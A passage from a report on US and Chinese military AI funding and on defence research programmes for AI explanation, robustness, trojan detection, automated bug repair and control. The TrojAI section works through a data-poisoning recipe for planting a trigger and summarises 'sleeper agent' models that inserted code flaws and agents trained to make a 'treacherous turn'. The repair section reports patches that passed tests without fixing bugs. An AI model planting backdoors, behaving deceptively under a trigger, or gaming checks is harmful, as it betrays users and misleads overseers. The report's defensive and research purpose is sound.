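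DARPA shifted money towards hardware instead. Its request for electronics research rose from $731 million to just over $1 billion while its AI budget line shrank. The Pentagon's 2027 request would also reduce basic research across all subjects from $2.4 billion to $2.1 billion, partly because the department is taking money away from research it considers weak or not specific to defence. Rivalry with China has so far increased requests to buy computers and drones more than requests for early research, the stage most open to outside scrutiny.

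### A customer for models it did not fund

In 2024, the latest year with actual figures for both private investment and federal spending, investors put $109 billion into American AI companies, about 28 times the $3.9 billion that federal agencies spent on AI research of every kind. The comparison is rough, because investors' money also pays for sales staff and offices. But it leaves out the large sums that Google, Microsoft and others spend from their own revenue, so the true gap is probably wider.

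DARPA could once steer a field by choosing which laboratories to support. Now the companies that make frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models, choose the training data, decide what the models should refuse to do and run their own safety tests before the Pentagon receives them. The Pentagon offers such models to its whole workforce through its GenAI.mil platform. In May 2026 it announced agreements with eight companies, including OpenAI and SpaceX, to run their AI on its classified networks.

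A customer can still influence a product by setting conditions in the contract, rewarding one supplier over another or refusing to buy, and the Pentagon has tried all three. But a customer generally acts late, when changing a model is expensive, and focuses on the features it needs for its own work. The government may also buy far less than the public does, so a company can sometimes afford to refuse its terms.

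Government-owned computers would give the Pentagon somewhat more independence, because it could run a company's model in its own buildings without relying on the company's data centres. It could also more easily adapt the model to secret uses that its maker and outside researchers never see. The budget request includes money to evaluate AI tools and autonomous systems, but officials justify it as a way to drop poorly performing models and "expedite delivery", which serves the military as the operator of those systems. Any use of the same computers to look for dangers to the public would depend on instructions that the budget does not contain.

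### Military-civil fusion

In China, too, civilian organisations lead in a technology the military wants. The government has tried to solve this problem through military-civil fusion, a policy of making civilian research and industry serve military needs and vice versa. The idea is decades old, but Xi Jinping made it a national strategy in 2015, and in 2017 he became head of a new commission to carry it out across ministries, provinces and the armed forces. Officials have used the phrase less since foreign governments began citing it as a reason for sanctions, but the aim remains.

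The People's Liberation Army (PLA), which includes China's navy and air force, answers to the Communist Party through the Central Military Commission (CMC), which Xi Jinping also chairs. The CMC's Science and Technology Commission seeks out and funds promising research, so foreign writers often compare it to DARPA. The CMC's Equipment Development Department oversees weapons purchases. The Academy of Military Sciences both conducts research and writes doctrine, a combination with no close American equivalent, and the National University of Defense Technology trains officers and builds supercomputers.

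Seven civilian universities with long ties to the arms industry, known as the "Seven Sons of National Defence", also do much military research. They include Beihang University in Beijing and the Harbin Institute of Technology. The industry ministry supervises them, and many of their graduates join state-owned defence groups. Defence work is part of these universities' purpose, whereas an American university can take Pentagon grants and remain mostly civilian.

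China does not publish a military budget like the American one. Its legislature approves a total for defence, about 1.78 trillion yuan ($249 billion) in 2025, with no published line for AI. Foreign governments and researchers believe that China's real military spending is higher than this total. Outsiders cannot follow a Chinese equivalent of the AI Arsenal from request to appropriation, or learn what officials requested but did not get.

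*Myths and Realities of China's Military-Civil Fusion Strategy* (2021), by Elsa Kania and Lorand Laskai, published by the Center for a New American Security, argues that fusion was partly an attempt to copy American links between universities, companies and the Pentagon, and that China adopted it because its own links were weak. State-owned arms makers guarded their business, and private firms struggled to obtain security licences. American officials often describe fusion as if the army already had access to any Chinese company's technology, which the paper disputes. The Party can compel companies to cooperate, which Washington can do only within legal limits, but the resulting products are not necessarily useful to soldiers.

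### What PLA tenders reveal

Researchers have no budget figures for the PLA's AI spending, so they study the notices in which its units ask for goods and announce winning suppliers. Most of this work comes from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University. *Harnessed Lightning* (2021), by Ryan Fedasiuk, Jennifer Melot and Ben Murphy, examined more than 66,000 procurement records from 2020 and identified 343 contracts for AI equipment. The purchases included autonomous vehicles, tools for analysing intelligence and software to predict when machines would need repair. Extrapolating from this small sample, the paper estimated that the PLA was spending at least $1.6 billion a year on AI. Of the 273 suppliers it identified, only 22 were then under the American export controls and sanctions it checked.

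A later CSET study, *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (2025) by Cole McFaul, Sam Bresnick and Daniel Chou, examined 2,857 notices of AI-related awards from 2023 and 2024. State-owned defence groups and their institutes were still among the leading winners. But of the 338 organisations that had won at least two contracts, nearly three-quarters were companies that reported no state ownership, and most of those companies were founded after 2010. This is the best evidence that fusion has opened the market to newcomers, at least for some kinds of work.

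A count of contracts does not show how much of the PLA's AI comes from private companies, because it gives a translation program the same weight as a missile's guidance system. It also omits secret purchases, which probably include the most sensitive weapons, where established defence groups have an advantage. Some companies counted as private may also have state investors that they hide behind several layers of ownership or do not report.

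Requests for proposals show what officers want, which may be more than they can get. *China's Military AI Wish List* (2026), a CSET study of thousands of these requests, found units seeking help with combining sensor data, controlling drones and making decisions faster. A Reuters investigation in October 2025 found a dozen PLA tenders from that year that mentioned models from DeepSeek, a private Chinese company. The PLA is apparently becoming a customer for commercial models, much as the Pentagon has. A tender or agreement in either country does not establish that soldiers use the product or that it works in combat.

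### Computing power and model quality

The United States has a large lead in computing power. Konstantin Pilz and colleagues compiled data on about 500 AI supercomputers for *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), and found that the United States had about 75% of their total performance and China 15%. The exact shares are doubtful, because the data covered perhaps a tenth to a fifth of world capacity and Chinese owners have become more secretive about their machines, but the United States is clearly ahead. American export controls have limited China's access to the best chips, and Chinese manufacturers cannot yet make enough good ones to replace them.

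The American lead in models is much smaller. According to Stanford's *AI Index*, the best American model scored about 9% higher than the best Chinese one in January 2024 on a popular ranking based on users' preferences, but less than 2% higher by February 2025. Users' preferences depend on how pleasant a model's answers are as well as on its ability, and in late 2026 the strongest Chinese models still trail the strongest public American ones by some months. American laboratories also have better models that they have not released.

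A few months' lead in models may matter less to an army than it seems, because armed forces take years to connect software to radios, aircraft and weapons, and to train people to use it. A Chinese unit with a slightly older model and good data could be ahead of an American one still waiting for permission to install the latest model. Computing power may be a more lasting advantage, because a military that wants thousands of AI agents working at once needs the chips to run them. But national totals don't measure how many chips each military can use, and the AI Arsenal is supposed to close the gap between the two on the American side.

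### Does each side's spending respond to the other's?

Total defence budgets show little sign that the United States and China are simply reacting to each other, in which case a jump in one budget should lead to a change in the other. The Pentagon's funding rose by 17% from fiscal year 2025 to fiscal year 2026, largely because of the 2025 reconciliation law. China's official defence budget grew by about 7% a year from 2022 to 2025, in both quiet and tense years. Overall budgets are a crude test because a government could shift money to AI without raising the total, and China does not publish the figures needed for a better one.

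There is stronger evidence that the rivalry shapes military thinking than that it determines how much each country spends. In *Battlefield Singularity* (2017), Kania used Chinese military writings to show that PLA strategists had closely followed the Pentagon's "Third Offset", a 2014 plan to keep the US military lead through technologies such as autonomy. Some feared that China would fall behind again, and the PLA's ideas about "intelligentized" warfare developed partly in response. American officials have since cited Chinese plans in much the same way.

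Chips are the clearest case of one country spending in response to the other's actions. The United States restricted sales of advanced chips to China in October 2022, and in May 2024 China set up a new state fund of 344 billion yuan (about $47 billion) for its semiconductor industry. The restrictions added urgency to a policy that dated from 2014, when China created its first such fund.

Pressures other than rivalry with China explain much of what happened to the Pentagon's 2027 request. The war with Iran used up munitions, and Rogers said that any surviving package would have to address the resulting budget shortfall. Senators named Russia, Iran and North Korea alongside China as reasons to spend, then gave priority to munitions, missile defence and drones. Emil Michael, the under secretary who oversees DARPA, suggested that without reconciliation, a congressional budget procedure, the Pentagon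 might have to give up some expensive weapons to pay for cheap autonomous ones.

China affects American spending mostly by making large budget requests easier to justify. How much Congress approves, and for what, depends heavily on wars elsewhere, jobs at home and Senate rules. This weakens the common argument that rivalry prevents either country from slowing down for safety. The US government already cuts AI research and delays computers for domestic reasons, so it has more freedom to choose its pace than talk of a race implies.

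### How each side reads the other

Analysts at Fudan University in Shanghai describe American AI policy much as an American might describe China's military-civil fusion. Their *From Industry Deregulation to Security Integration* (2026) argues that the Trump administration first removed regulations on AI companies and then began to draw them into the national security system. It cites a national laboratory programme, early government access to frontier models and NSPM-11, the presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 on AI in military and intelligence agencies. The analysts expect the companies to lose some of their freedom to choose partners and limit how their models are used, and expect countries that are not close American partners to find advanced AI harder to obtain.

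The analysts recognise that American agencies disagree. The Commerce Department worries about powerful models leaking abroad, while the NSA wants to keep using them. The analysts draw on American experts and news reports, and so have far more material than an American studying the PLA would have. They work at universities and do not speak for China's military, and their paper covers little of China's own programmes.

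American assessments of China tend to overstate its unity, because the Party publishes its plans while disputes over carrying them out mostly stay private. Readers in Beijing could also mistake a published plan for a finished system if they relied on the Pentagon's budget overview, which announces a "unified national security approach" to AI computing that Congress has not funded.

The Fudan analysts worry most about a crisis in which both militaries rely on AI to interpret events. Software may present a local incident as a sign of attack, and commanders may have little time to question it. Neither side knows much about where the other uses AI or how closely people supervise it, and the analysts see no reliable channel for reporting an accident. They think faster adoption by one military will probably push others to catch up. The spending record only partly supports that prediction, but a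 government that believes the prediction may still buy AI faster, before its testers are ready.

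## What defence programmes on explanation, robustness and security have found

Since 2017, DARPA and IARPA have run several large research programmes on how to check AI systems, protect them from attack or use them to protect other software. Much of this work used models small enough for a university group to train, so the tools became outdated quickly once companies began selling far larger ones. Some findings have lasted better, especially those about how people use explanations and how easily a good test score can mislead a buyer.

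### Explanations and the people who read them

DARPA planned its Explainable AI programme in 2015, soon after neural networks had overtaken older methods at recognising images. The networks produced answers without explanations. If software flagged activity for an intelligence analyst to investigate, the analyst could not tell whether the activity was important or the software was wrong.

The programme ran from 2017 to 2021. Eleven teams built systems that explained their decisions, another team studied the psychology of explanation, and the Naval Research Laboratory ran the evaluation. Charles River Analytics, which led one of the teams, said its four-year contract was worth close to $8 million.

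Some teams built models simple enough for a person to follow. Others trained neural networks to give reasons with their answers, or experimented on a finished network from outside and built a simpler model that imitated it. DARPA had been too pessimistic in assuming that easily understood systems would be less accurate. *Explainable AI (XAI)*, a presentation of the programme's results by its second manager, Matt Turek, gives a counterexample. A team at Berkeley used an explanation method to check whether a network was using the same kind of evidence as it had in training. The check raised accuracy from 82.3% to 85.0% on pictures of birds and from 87.5% to 88.9% on aircraft. These gains are small, and many of the categories in these tasks look nearly alike.

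It was harder to establish whether explanations improved people's judgement. About 12,700 people took part in the programme's user studies, 1,900 of them under a researcher's supervision. Participants preferred systems that gave explanations, but people can like an explanation without learning anything from it. According to Turek, explanations improved performance only when the task was hard enough for people to need help. They were most useful when the AI was wrong, but the effort of interpreting them sometimes made people perform worse.

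In *From “no clear winner” to an effective Explainable Artificial Intelligence process*, Dodge, Anderson and colleagues at Oregon State University describe how 124 people watched an AI play a simple strategy game in which it had to choose which of four areas to attack. One group saw no explanation. The others saw a heat map of what the AI was attending to, a chart of the rewards it expected, or both. Participants predicted the AI's next move at 14 points and, at the end, wrote down how they thought it worked. Only people who saw both explanations described the AI significantly better than those who saw none. In every group, the accuracy of predictions varied greatly from one decision to the next, with no sign that people improved with practice.

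The researchers then changed how people used the explanations, borrowing the after-action review that the US Army devised in the 1970s. In these reviews, soldiers compare what should have happened with what did happen and ask why. In a new experiment, participants looked for flaws in the reasoning of an AI playing another strategy game. Everyone had the same explanations, but the researchers led only some of them through the review questions. Those participants reported 13.2 problems on average, against 6.3 for the rest. They also found more of the ten known flaws, and a larger share of their reports were correct.

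This is probably the programme's most useful result for an army. An operator with a few seconds to approve each target has no time for a structured review, and adding an explanation to the screen may not help much. The review could still help testers before the system reaches the operator.

People can also understand how a system behaves without knowing when to trust it. In a study by Rutgers University and GE Healthcare, explanations helped radiologists predict whether a program would diagnose a collapsed lung. The radiologists were better at this than at predicting whether the patient actually had one.

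DARPA's Explainable AI programme was mainly about reliability for the operator, although its medical and driving studies were also relevant to public safety. It released code, papers and lessons through a public toolkit, XAITK. Many of the techniques were for networks that sort pictures into categories or choose among a few moves, and they do not transfer easily to a frontier model that writes long answers and takes many steps. Such a model can also write a convincing account of its reasoning that does not match how it reached the answer. Newer interpretability research therefore looks for evidence in a model's internal activity, though people still have to use that evidence well.

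### Defences against deceptive inputs

DARPA's next programme, Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD), was about inputs that an enemy designs to fool a system. DARPA (2019) gave the example of a stop sign with a few visual alterations. A person would still read it correctly, but the vision software of a self-driving car took it for a 45 mph speed limit sign. Existing defences protected against particular attacks known in advance, so an attacker could get round them with a different one. GARD sought defences that would work against a wide range of attacks.

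Defences needed better testing, because researchers can easily overrate one that they have attacked only in the ways they expected. DARPA (2021) released a testbed called Armory, which runs a defence against known attacks and lets researchers vary the conditions. Armory draws on the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, a software library that began outside DARPA's GARD programme, which worked to improve it. According to ExecutiveGov (2021), GARD's researchers also used a public set of real-world examples of adversarial patches, which are printed patterns that cause software to misidentify what a camera sees.

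GARD was due to wind down in fiscal year 2024, and DARPA passed some of its tools to the Pentagon's AI office. Turek told DefenseScoop (2024) that the programme had built "state-of-the-art defenses" against both physical attacks and noise patterns. This is the sponsor's own assessment, and a state-of-the-art defence may still be weak. According to DARPA's *GARD* page, attacks are becoming stronger against countermeasures while requiring less knowledge of the target. The programme has "Guaranteeing" in its name, but its public products are mostly tools for testing and defence, which fall well short of a guarantee.

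GARD contributed to defence against enemies, and its results could also make civilian cars and cameras safer. Turek told ClearanceJobs (2024) that Google researchers had helped create some of the algorithms and that DARPA had released open-source tools. The Pentagon can adapt these tools to its own needs and has no obvious reason to publish its versions.

Printed patches remain a problem for drones and targeting aids. But an attacker can mislead a frontier model with ordinary language, for example by hiding instructions in a web page it reads or by persuading it to ignore its safety rules. GARD's defences for images are of limited help against these attacks. It is still sound to test a defence, as GARD did, against attackers who know about it and can change their methods.

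### How to plant a trigger and score a detector

In GARD's stop-sign example, the attacker changes the input to a finished system. IARPA's TrojAI programme dealt with an attacker who interferes earlier, during training, and plants a trojan, a hidden behaviour that occurs only when the input contains a particular trigger. IARPA assumed that the buyer receives a finished model from an outside supplier and cannot inspect the training data, which is how most organisations obtain AI.

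*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes how the evaluators built their test cases. In early rounds, they placed pictures of traffic signs on street scenes and used a coloured polygon as the trigger. The following example uses the same method with invented numbers.

An attacker gains access to a training set of 10,000 pictures, 2,000 for each of five kinds of sign. The attacker adds a small red polygon to 100 of the stop sign pictures and changes their labels to "speed limit". The attacker also adds the polygon to 100 pictures of other signs but leaves their labels correct.

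Training adjusts the network's weights, the internal numbers that determine its answers, until the answers match the labels as closely as possible. The best way to match all the labels is to learn to call a stop sign a speed limit only when it has a polygon. The network would get the 1,900 unaltered stop signs wrong if it called every stop sign a speed limit, and the 100 other signs wrong if it called everything with a polygon a speed limit.

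The buyer tests the network on 1,000 new, ordinary pictures, and it classifies 980 correctly, as many as a clean network would. But when the attacker puts the polygon on 100 new stop signs, the network classifies 97 of them as speed-limit signs. The buyer's test could not have revealed this because none of its pictures contained the polygon.

A detector examines the network and scores from 0 to 1 how likely it is to contain a trojan. TrojAI's teams relied mostly on two methods. Weight analysis searches for statistical oddities in the weights without running any pictures through the network. It is fast, but it became much less effective on large models. Trigger inversion works backwards from the network's outputs to look for a small change that would make the network put many pictures in the same wrong category. It worked better on large models but needed far more computing, and it generally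 assumes that the trigger is small and consistent. An attacker can violate that assumption by using a colour filter over the whole picture as the trigger.

Suppose an evaluator tests the detector on four trojaned networks and four clean ones. The trojaned networks score 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3, and the clean ones score 0.7, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1. Of the 16 possible pairs of a trojaned network and a clean one, the trojaned network scores higher in 4 + 4 + 3 + 2 = 13, so the detector's AUC ("area under the curve") is 13/16, or about 0.81. A perfect detector has an AUC of 1, and random guessing averages 0.5.

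IARPA initially measured detectors by cross-entropy, which heavily penalises confident mistakes. If a detector gives a clean network a score of *p*, the penalty is −ln(1 − *p*). The penalty is 1.20 for a score of 0.7 and 4.61 for a score of 0.99, although a buyer who rejects everything above 0.5 would wrongly reject the network in both cases. Teams spent much of their time adjusting the scores to avoid large penalties, so IARPA eventually made AUC the main measure.

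Neither measure accounts for how rare trojans are. About half of TrojAI's test models contained a trojan, while a real buyer would hope for far fewer. Suppose a detector catches 90% of trojaned networks and wrongly flags 10% of clean ones, and an agency uses it to check 1,000 networks.

| | Half contain a trojan | One in 100 contains a trojan |
|---|---|---|
| Trojaned networks flagged | 450 | 9 |
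| Clean networks flagged | 50 | 99 |
| Share of alarms that are correct | 90% | 8% |
| Trojaned networks missed | 50 | 1 |

If it costs $20,000 to investigate each alarm, the agency in the right-hand column spends $2.16 million to find nine trojans, including $1.98 million on clean networks. It could save money by trying to repair every flagged network without investigating first. But repairs usually reduce accuracy, so the agency would probably make 99 clean networks slightly worse. Staff who find that eleven in twelve alarms are false may also start to ignore alarms.

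### What TrojAI found

IARPA announced TrojAI in February 2019, started it in 2020 and extended it in 2022. The last rounds date from late 2024. The evaluators trained 19,264 models for tasks that included recognising objects, answering questions and spotting malicious files. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, a civilian agency, ran each team's detector on models the team had never seen.

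The best trigger-inversion detector had an AUC of 0.91 in the first round. In later rounds where teams reported results for this method, the best AUC ranged from 0.86 to 1.00, except in a round on network traffic, where it was 0.71. Many detectors did well partly because their developers had tuned them to one round, and they were less reliable on other kinds of model.

Some of the perfect scores came from a round on large language models, the kind behind today's chatbots, but that round tested detectors on only twelve models. Evaluators later tried the four best detectors on twelve other language models, whose triggers worked less than 95% of the time, and the worst detector did no better than guessing. An attacker may accept an unreliable trigger, particularly if many people use the model and the attacker can keep trying. Weaker triggers made little difference in an earlier round on question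 answering, so the problem may not be general. Still, a perfect score on twelve models is poor evidence that a detector is ready to use.

False alarms were a problem throughout the programme. Some came from networks that had learned badly, and others from what the researchers call natural trojans. A network that has mostly seen cows on grass may treat grass as evidence of a cow, and an attacker could exploit this almost as easily as a planted trigger. A detector that flags such a network has found a real weakness, even though nobody planted it. Reese and colleagues conclude that some of their methods can also help find and fix ordinary safety flaws.

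The two agencies also worked together. In 2020, researchers at Carnegie Mellon University used a tool from Explainable AI on TrojAI's networks and found that a person with the tool identified trojaned networks better than the automated detectors of the time. They also showed that someone who did not know the exact trigger could find a substitute that worked, so a trojan planted by one government might be useful to another.

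Nobody has found a dependable way to remove a trojan. One team's method scored 0.94 on a measure that rewards both weakening the trigger and preserving the model's normal performance, but a repaired model may still have weaknesses. Reese and colleagues also discuss an outside experiment on "sleeper agents", language models that behaved helpfully when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted security flaws into code when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. Training on adversarial examples sometimes taught the models to recognise their trigger more precisely, which made the behaviour harder to find.

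A small part of the work concerned loss of control. The evaluators looked for a "treacherous turn", in which an AI system cooperates until it has a chance to gain by acting against people's wishes. They trained agents in simple simulated worlds that rewarded such a turn. None developed one naturally, but the evaluators could easily train the behaviour in deliberately. The lack of a natural case is weak evidence about frontier models, which have far more knowledge and many more ways to act.

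TrojAI was unusually open for an intelligence programme. IARPA published training models and let outsiders enter the public competition, although fewer took part than it had hoped. The largest model it tested had nine billion parameters (adjustable numbers), which is small by current standards, and the programme did not cover advanced reasoning models or AI agents. The final report describes large language models as a "security crisis" because a trigger could be an abstract idea or a turn in a conversation, which leaves too many possibilities to search.

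Probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity, detected trojan behaviour in some of TrojAI's language models. Probes are closer to current interpretability research than the programme's early methods, but their success depended on how the evaluators had trained the trojan into the model.

### The AI Cyber Challenge

DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, held from 2023 to 2025, used AI to find and repair flaws in ordinary software. The Advanced Research Projects Agency for Health, a civilian agency, was a partner because hospitals, like banks and power companies, depend on open-source code that volunteers often maintain. *ATLANTIS* (2025), the winning team's paper, explains that DARPA's earlier Cyber Grand Challenge had used simplified programs on an artificial computer system. In the AI Cyber Challenge, the teams worked on real projects, including the network analyser Wireshark.

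Seven of 42 teams reached the final, where their systems ran for about 143 hours without human help. Every team used fuzzing, an established technique that feeds a program huge numbers of altered inputs until something breaks. Most also had language models read the code and work out inputs that fuzzing would probably miss. Language models then wrote the patches, which could earn three times as many points as proof that a flaw existed.

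The organisers planted 63 flaws in the code, most of them new variations on historical ones so that the language models could not have memorised the answers. According to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025), the teams together found 54 (86%) and patched 43 (68%). In the semifinal a year earlier, teams had found 22 and patched 15 (DARPA, 2024), or 37% and 25%. The two rounds are not strictly comparable, because the semifinal required a team to prove that a flaw existed before it got credit for a patch, and the final dropped this rule.

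Each finalist could spend $85,000 on cloud computing and $50,000 on language models, but none used its full budget. Together they spent $359,000, including $82,000 on language models, according to DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation*. DARPA gives an average cost of about $152 per task, but it counts every success as a task, including a correct verdict on someone else's bug report. Dividing the total by the 43 patched flaws gives about $8,300 each. This overstates what a single efficient system would cost per flaw, because the seven teams were often repairing the same flaws. Neither figure includes two years of engineering or the $29.5 million DARPA set aside for prizes.

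The teams also found flaws that nobody had planted. DARPA initially counted 18, with 11 patches. *SoK*, a later study by Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026), found 25 distinct ones, of which the teams had patched 12. Members of the winning team, two other teams and the company that organised the contest helped write the study, so they have an interest in the contest's reputation. But they had access to code and logs that outsiders lacked, and they report many failures.

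One of those failures was that some patches were wrong, including about 16% of the winning team's and 21% of the runner-up's. Zhang and colleagues also tested two simpler repair tools, including Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code as it stood in August 2025. Of the patches that passed every automatic check, experts rejected 38% of one tool's and 46% of the other's. Some patches stopped a program from running forever by limiting its number of steps, without fixing the cause. Another stopped an image library from crashing but made it produce the wrong colours along edges. A maintainer who accepted every patch that passed the tests would make the same kind of mistake as the buyer of the trojaned network.

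Differences in the final scores were mostly due to reliability. Team Atlanta, whose system kept working throughout, won with 392.8 points to the runner-up's 219.4. The second- and third-placed systems stopped making progress partway, probably when Wireshark filled their disks. In laboratory conditions, fuzzing alone found 34 of the 63 planted flaws. The contest is therefore good evidence that teams can build useful automated systems, but a poor guide to how much each team's AI contributed.

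DARPA required the finalists to release their systems as open source and offered another $1.4 million to help put the technology into real software. Researchers are now adapting the systems for maintainers, who rarely have computing budgets as large as the finalists had. Others have reused software flaws from the contest as test material. *A Systematic Study of LLM-Based Architectures for Automated Patching* (2026), for example, uses the Java flaws to compare ways of organising a repair system.

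The challenge directly benefited the public by making the repaired software more secure for everyone who uses it. It also relied on frontier models, and Anthropic, Google and OpenAI each donated $350,000 of credits for the final. But the teams used these models as tools, and the contest did not examine whether the models themselves could be trusted. Models have since become much better at finding and repairing flaws. Zhang and colleagues cite Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in early 2026 and expect stronger models to allow simpler systems. The contest scores therefore probably understate what such a system could do now, for attackers as well as defenders.

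### Mathematical guarantees and tests of fielded systems

These programmes mostly judged systems by testing them, which covers only the cases that someone thought to try. DARPA's AI Quantified programme, for which it sought proposals in 2024, aims to use mathematics to predict when an AI system will have a given ability and to guarantee its performance under stated conditions. How much a guarantee helps depends on those conditions. A guarantee that the traffic-sign network reads 98% of ordinary pictures correctly would be true even of the trojaned version. To rule out the attack, the guarantee would have to cover pictures with every kind of mark an enemy might add, which is much harder to prove.

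Another DARPA programme, SABER, tests the security of AI in battlefield systems. It aims to build a team that attacks these systems as an enemy would, using cyberattacks, electronic warfare and deceptive inputs. GARD's patches tested how well software could interpret an image, but a drone also has a radio link, other sensors and perhaps an operator, any of which might expose a new weakness or catch a mistake. Both programmes mainly serve the military's own need for reliable and secure systems. SABER's findings are less likely than TrojAI's to become public, because an enemy could use a list of weaknesses in equipment already in service.

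## AI Forge, a research programme shared by military and civilian agencies

On 1 June 2026, DARPA and the National Science Foundation (NSF) announced AI Forge, a research programme in which AI companies supply university teams with large models and computing power. Teams in most of the earlier programmes lacked both. The two agencies developed AI Forge with CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing body. Military and civilian agencies share responsibility for the programme, but they describe its purpose almost entirely in terms of national security.

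### From one sentence to fifteen problems

AI Forge began with a sentence in the White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 that called for DARPA to lead a programme, with CAISI and NSF, on interpretability, control and adversarial robustness. In *Emerging Technology*, the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, had similarly urged the White House to make AI assurance and security a research priority in the plan.

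In January 2026, eight frontier AI companies met the chief AI officers of more than fifteen military and intelligence agencies, along with other officials, to agree on what researchers should study. The result was DARPA's *AI Forge*, an agenda of fifteen "challenges", five in each of three areas, which the agency plans to revise every six months. In the document, DARPA does not name the eight companies or list any universities among the participants, although universities will do the research.

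The control area covers ways to keep AI systems within limits that people set and to correct or stop them when they go wrong. It addresses loss of control more directly than the other areas do, since DARPA wants to prepare for more capable systems as well as manage current ones.

### Finding the cause of an answer

DARPA objects that many interpretability methods find only correlations. For example, a hypothetical model reads intelligence reports and marks some as urgent. Researchers examine 200 of the urgent reports and find that a pattern of internal activity associated with missiles was present for 180 of them. They might conclude that the model treats missiles as urgent.

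To check, the researchers run the same reports again while suppressing that pattern, and only 12 of the model's verdicts change. Another pattern, associated with the letterhead of one field office, is present for 150 reports, and suppressing it changes 130 verdicts. The model relies mostly on whether a report came from that office, so it will probably miss an urgent missile report from another. The researchers can test that prediction on new reports. If it fails, their explanation was wrong or incomplete.

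The first interpretability challenge is to make this kind of causal test work on large models in military use, so that operators can predict and audit a system's behaviour. This is hard because a frontier model has too many internal patterns to test one at a time, and some matter only in combination. Suppressing a pattern can also put the model into a state that never occurs in normal use, so the changed verdict may be misleading. The explanation may also stop being true when the model's circumstances change. DARPA wants researchers to find out how a model's internal mechanisms behave under stress and shift during operation.

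Automation would help with the scale of the work, and DARPA has made it a separate challenge. But the agency warns that automatically written explanations could be "fluent but unfaithful narratives".

### Tracing a failure from outside

The second interpretability challenge is to find out why a system failed after a long series of actions, without seeing the model's internal activity. Customers of a commercial model usually don't have access to that activity.

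Suppose an AI agent plans deliveries to army depots in 60 steps. At step 8 it misreads a depot's fuel stock, and at step 58 it sends out a convoy that later runs out of fuel. With only a log of the agent's actions, investigators have 60 steps to check. If the operators saved the agent's notes and the state of its environment after every step, the investigators can restart it from any point. Its behaviour varies between runs, so they restart it 20 times from each point they try.

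The agent fails in 18 of 20 runs when restarted from the end of step 30, so the cause probably lies earlier. It fails in 17 of 20 runs from step 15 but in only 3 of 20 from step 7. By continuing to halve the range, the investigators can identify step 8 in about six rounds, or 120 runs. Checking every step this way would take 1,200 runs. They can then correct the misread figure and run the agent again to confirm that the failure becomes rare.

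The method needs good records and a copy of the outside world where the agent can safely repeat its actions. It works best when a single mistake caused the failure. DARPA is equally interested in gradual drift, where no single step is clearly to blame. It wants tools that monitor systems in use, detect important failures and keep records that others can verify, so that operators can work out who was accountable. Civilian accident investigators could use the same tools, so this challenge could improve public safety as well as military reliability, provided that someone outside the operator's chain of command can see the records.

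### Training on data that nobody can fully check

The first robustness challenge concerns data poisoning, the attack whose effects IARPA's TrojAI programme tried to detect in finished models. DARPA now assumes that nobody can verify all the data used to train a model on much of the internet, and wants ways to limit the damage that bad data can do.

The agency warns that a "trivially small, constant number" of manipulated files may be enough to plant a backdoor. If the number is constant, an attacker does not need more files to attack a larger training set. An attacker who needs 300 files would have to supply one in every 1,000 files in a set of 300,000, but only one in every ten million in a set of three billion.

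One goal is to prove a limit on how much a group of suspect files can change a model's behaviour. A known method does this for simple tasks. Developers divide the training files among 101 small models by a fixed rule, so that each file reaches only one model, and then take a majority vote. Suppose 75 models classify a picture as a stop sign and 26 classify it as a speed limit sign. Each poisoned file can change at most one vote, so an attacker who adds 24 files can reduce the majority to 51 against 50 but cannot overturn it. This guarantee holds even if the developers find none of the poisoned files.

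But each model learns from only about 1% of the data. That may be acceptable for traffic signs, but a frontier model needs to learn from enormous amounts of data. DARPA leaves the choice of method open. Its other suggestions include training methods that are less sensitive to poisoning, and tests that reveal a backdoor's effects even when nobody can find the files that caused it. It also requires researchers to state which attacks they are defending against and at what stage of training.

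### Who decides what

AI Forge has a programme manager, Matthew Marge, but more people share the decisions than is usual at DARPA. *Frontier AI for National Security* (Marge, 2026) describes a governing council, led by DARPA with NSF as co-leader, that provides the basic funding and approves projects. The companies sit on a scientific advisory board, and there is a separate board for national security. The national security side contributes problems and realistic data, while the companies contribute computing power and credits for using their models.

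Riverside Research, a nonprofit, runs the forum through which all these parties work together. Riverside publishes the calls for proposals, passes the submissions to the council and negotiates subcontracts with the winners, according to *About AI Forge*, a page by GovSignals, which operates the forum's online platform. The council decides which teams may present their ideas at a "Pitch Day" and which of them receive money.

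Riverside is part of the defence world, not a neutral outsider. Riverside Research (2026) describes itself as a "national security nonprofit". Smith (2026) reported in *Dixon, Deptula Join Riverside Research Board of Trustees* that its new trustees were Stacey Dixon, a former head of IARPA, and David Deptula, a retired Air Force general. These connections would matter more if Riverside chose the projects.

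The companies have no final vote on projects, but they can influence the choice. They helped define the problems, and their representatives may read the universities' descriptions of their own strengths. Universities had to agree to this to respond to DARPA's *AI Forge Program* (2026), the request for information that the agency sent them in June. DARPA has not explained how much weight the council gives to the companies' advice.

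In the June request, DARPA said it intended participants to share intellectual property, preferably under open-source licences, and told universities that could not accept sharing not to respond. The forum's later rules call for permissive open-source licences, which let anyone use, change or sell the work. Formal ownership therefore matters less than usual, and a hospital or a foreign university could use a tool as freely as the Pentagon. Companies that take part also get early access to software, a pool of possible recruits and help from DARPA with clearances for secure facilities.

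The civilian agencies have a formal role in the programme but have not given it a distinct civilian purpose. Of the thirteen government sponsors that GovSignals lists, only NSF and CAISI are outside defence and intelligence. NSF announced the programme in almost the same words as DARPA. NSF assistant director Erwin Gianchandani said the work would benefit national security "and, ultimately, all Americans", but the announcement contains no separate goal for civilian uses of AI.

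### The first funding cycle and the second agenda

Nearly 130 universities answered DARPA's request within its three-week deadline. DARPA took the response as proof of urgent national demand for the programme, but it is better evidence that universities want research money and access to frontier models. Some AI alignment researchers also promoted the request, hoping to get their field's methods into government and military systems.

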